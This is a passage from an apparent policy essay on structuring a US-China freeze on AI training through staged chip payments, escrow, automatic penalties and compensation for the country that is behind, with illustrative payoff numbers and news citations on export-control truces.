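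Smaller instalments reduce the gain from walking away. Suppose the two countries split steps 4 to 6 into five rounds. In each round China brings in a fifth of its partners, at a cost of 3, and the United States then hands over a fifth of its payments, worth 5.2 to China and costing Washington 3.4. China never has more than it would at the end. The most the United States could gain by walking away falls from 9 to 3.4, which is what it would save by withholding its last payment.

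A third party could remove Washington's temptation to withhold the promised chips. Before each round, Washington would deposit the next instalment in a country both sides trusted. That country would release the chips once inspectors confirmed that the partners had joined, and return them if they had not.

Someone would still have to decide whether China had done its part, and the trade truce gives nobody that job. Washington says China is $17 billion behind on promised farm purchases. In The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026), a former senior American official said some in the government believe China has "overpromised and underdelivered". Beijing has linked larger purchases to the American tariff cuts.

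Automatic penalties would make it harder for either government to ignore a violation. China's minerals ban already works a little like this, because it will return after 27 January 2027 unless Beijing extends the pause again (Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026)). In VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, stresses that China has suspended the ban, not abolished it. The article also reports that the day after the extension, Washington announced a planned 20% tariff on China.

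Beijing said it reserved the right to respond but did not immediately reinstate the ban. An automatic clause might have ended the truce that day. Because automatic penalties prevent a government from forgiving a breach, small breaches should probably cost one instalment, and only a secret training run should cost the whole deposit.

Staging also takes time. Both countries would keep training during the first two steps, and Scher and colleagues warn that a gradual process gives states more chances to hide chips.

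### Paying a country for being behind

Some Americans would object that such compensation rewards China for being second and teaches it to ask for more. Compensation that depends on the size of the gap does reward a country for looking weak. In the chip example, China had 2 million chips and needed 1.7 million more. If it hid half a million of its chips, the same calculation would give it 2.2 million more.

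Deliberately falling behind would make less sense, since China's companies would lose customers and its army would lose capability for a payment that might never come. Washington could base the payment on the gap at a past date, so that China would gain nothing by hiding chips or slowing down later. The payment would compensate China for giving up its chance to catch up and for helping to enforce the freeze in other countries.

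The worry about growing demands is more serious, because chips delivered in one round strengthen China in the next negotiation, and China can ask for more at every renewal date. But in the staged example the United States ends with 9, so China could demand at most 9 more before Washington preferred no deal. A president might accept that risk for a freeze that worked, but would have trouble defending it to a Congress that already objects to selling China older chips.

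Payments to China could also encourage countries further behind, such as India or France, to start large AI projects before signing so that they would be offered more to join the freeze. Basing offers only on projects that began before the talks became public would remove most of that incentive, although a government that expected talks could still start one early.
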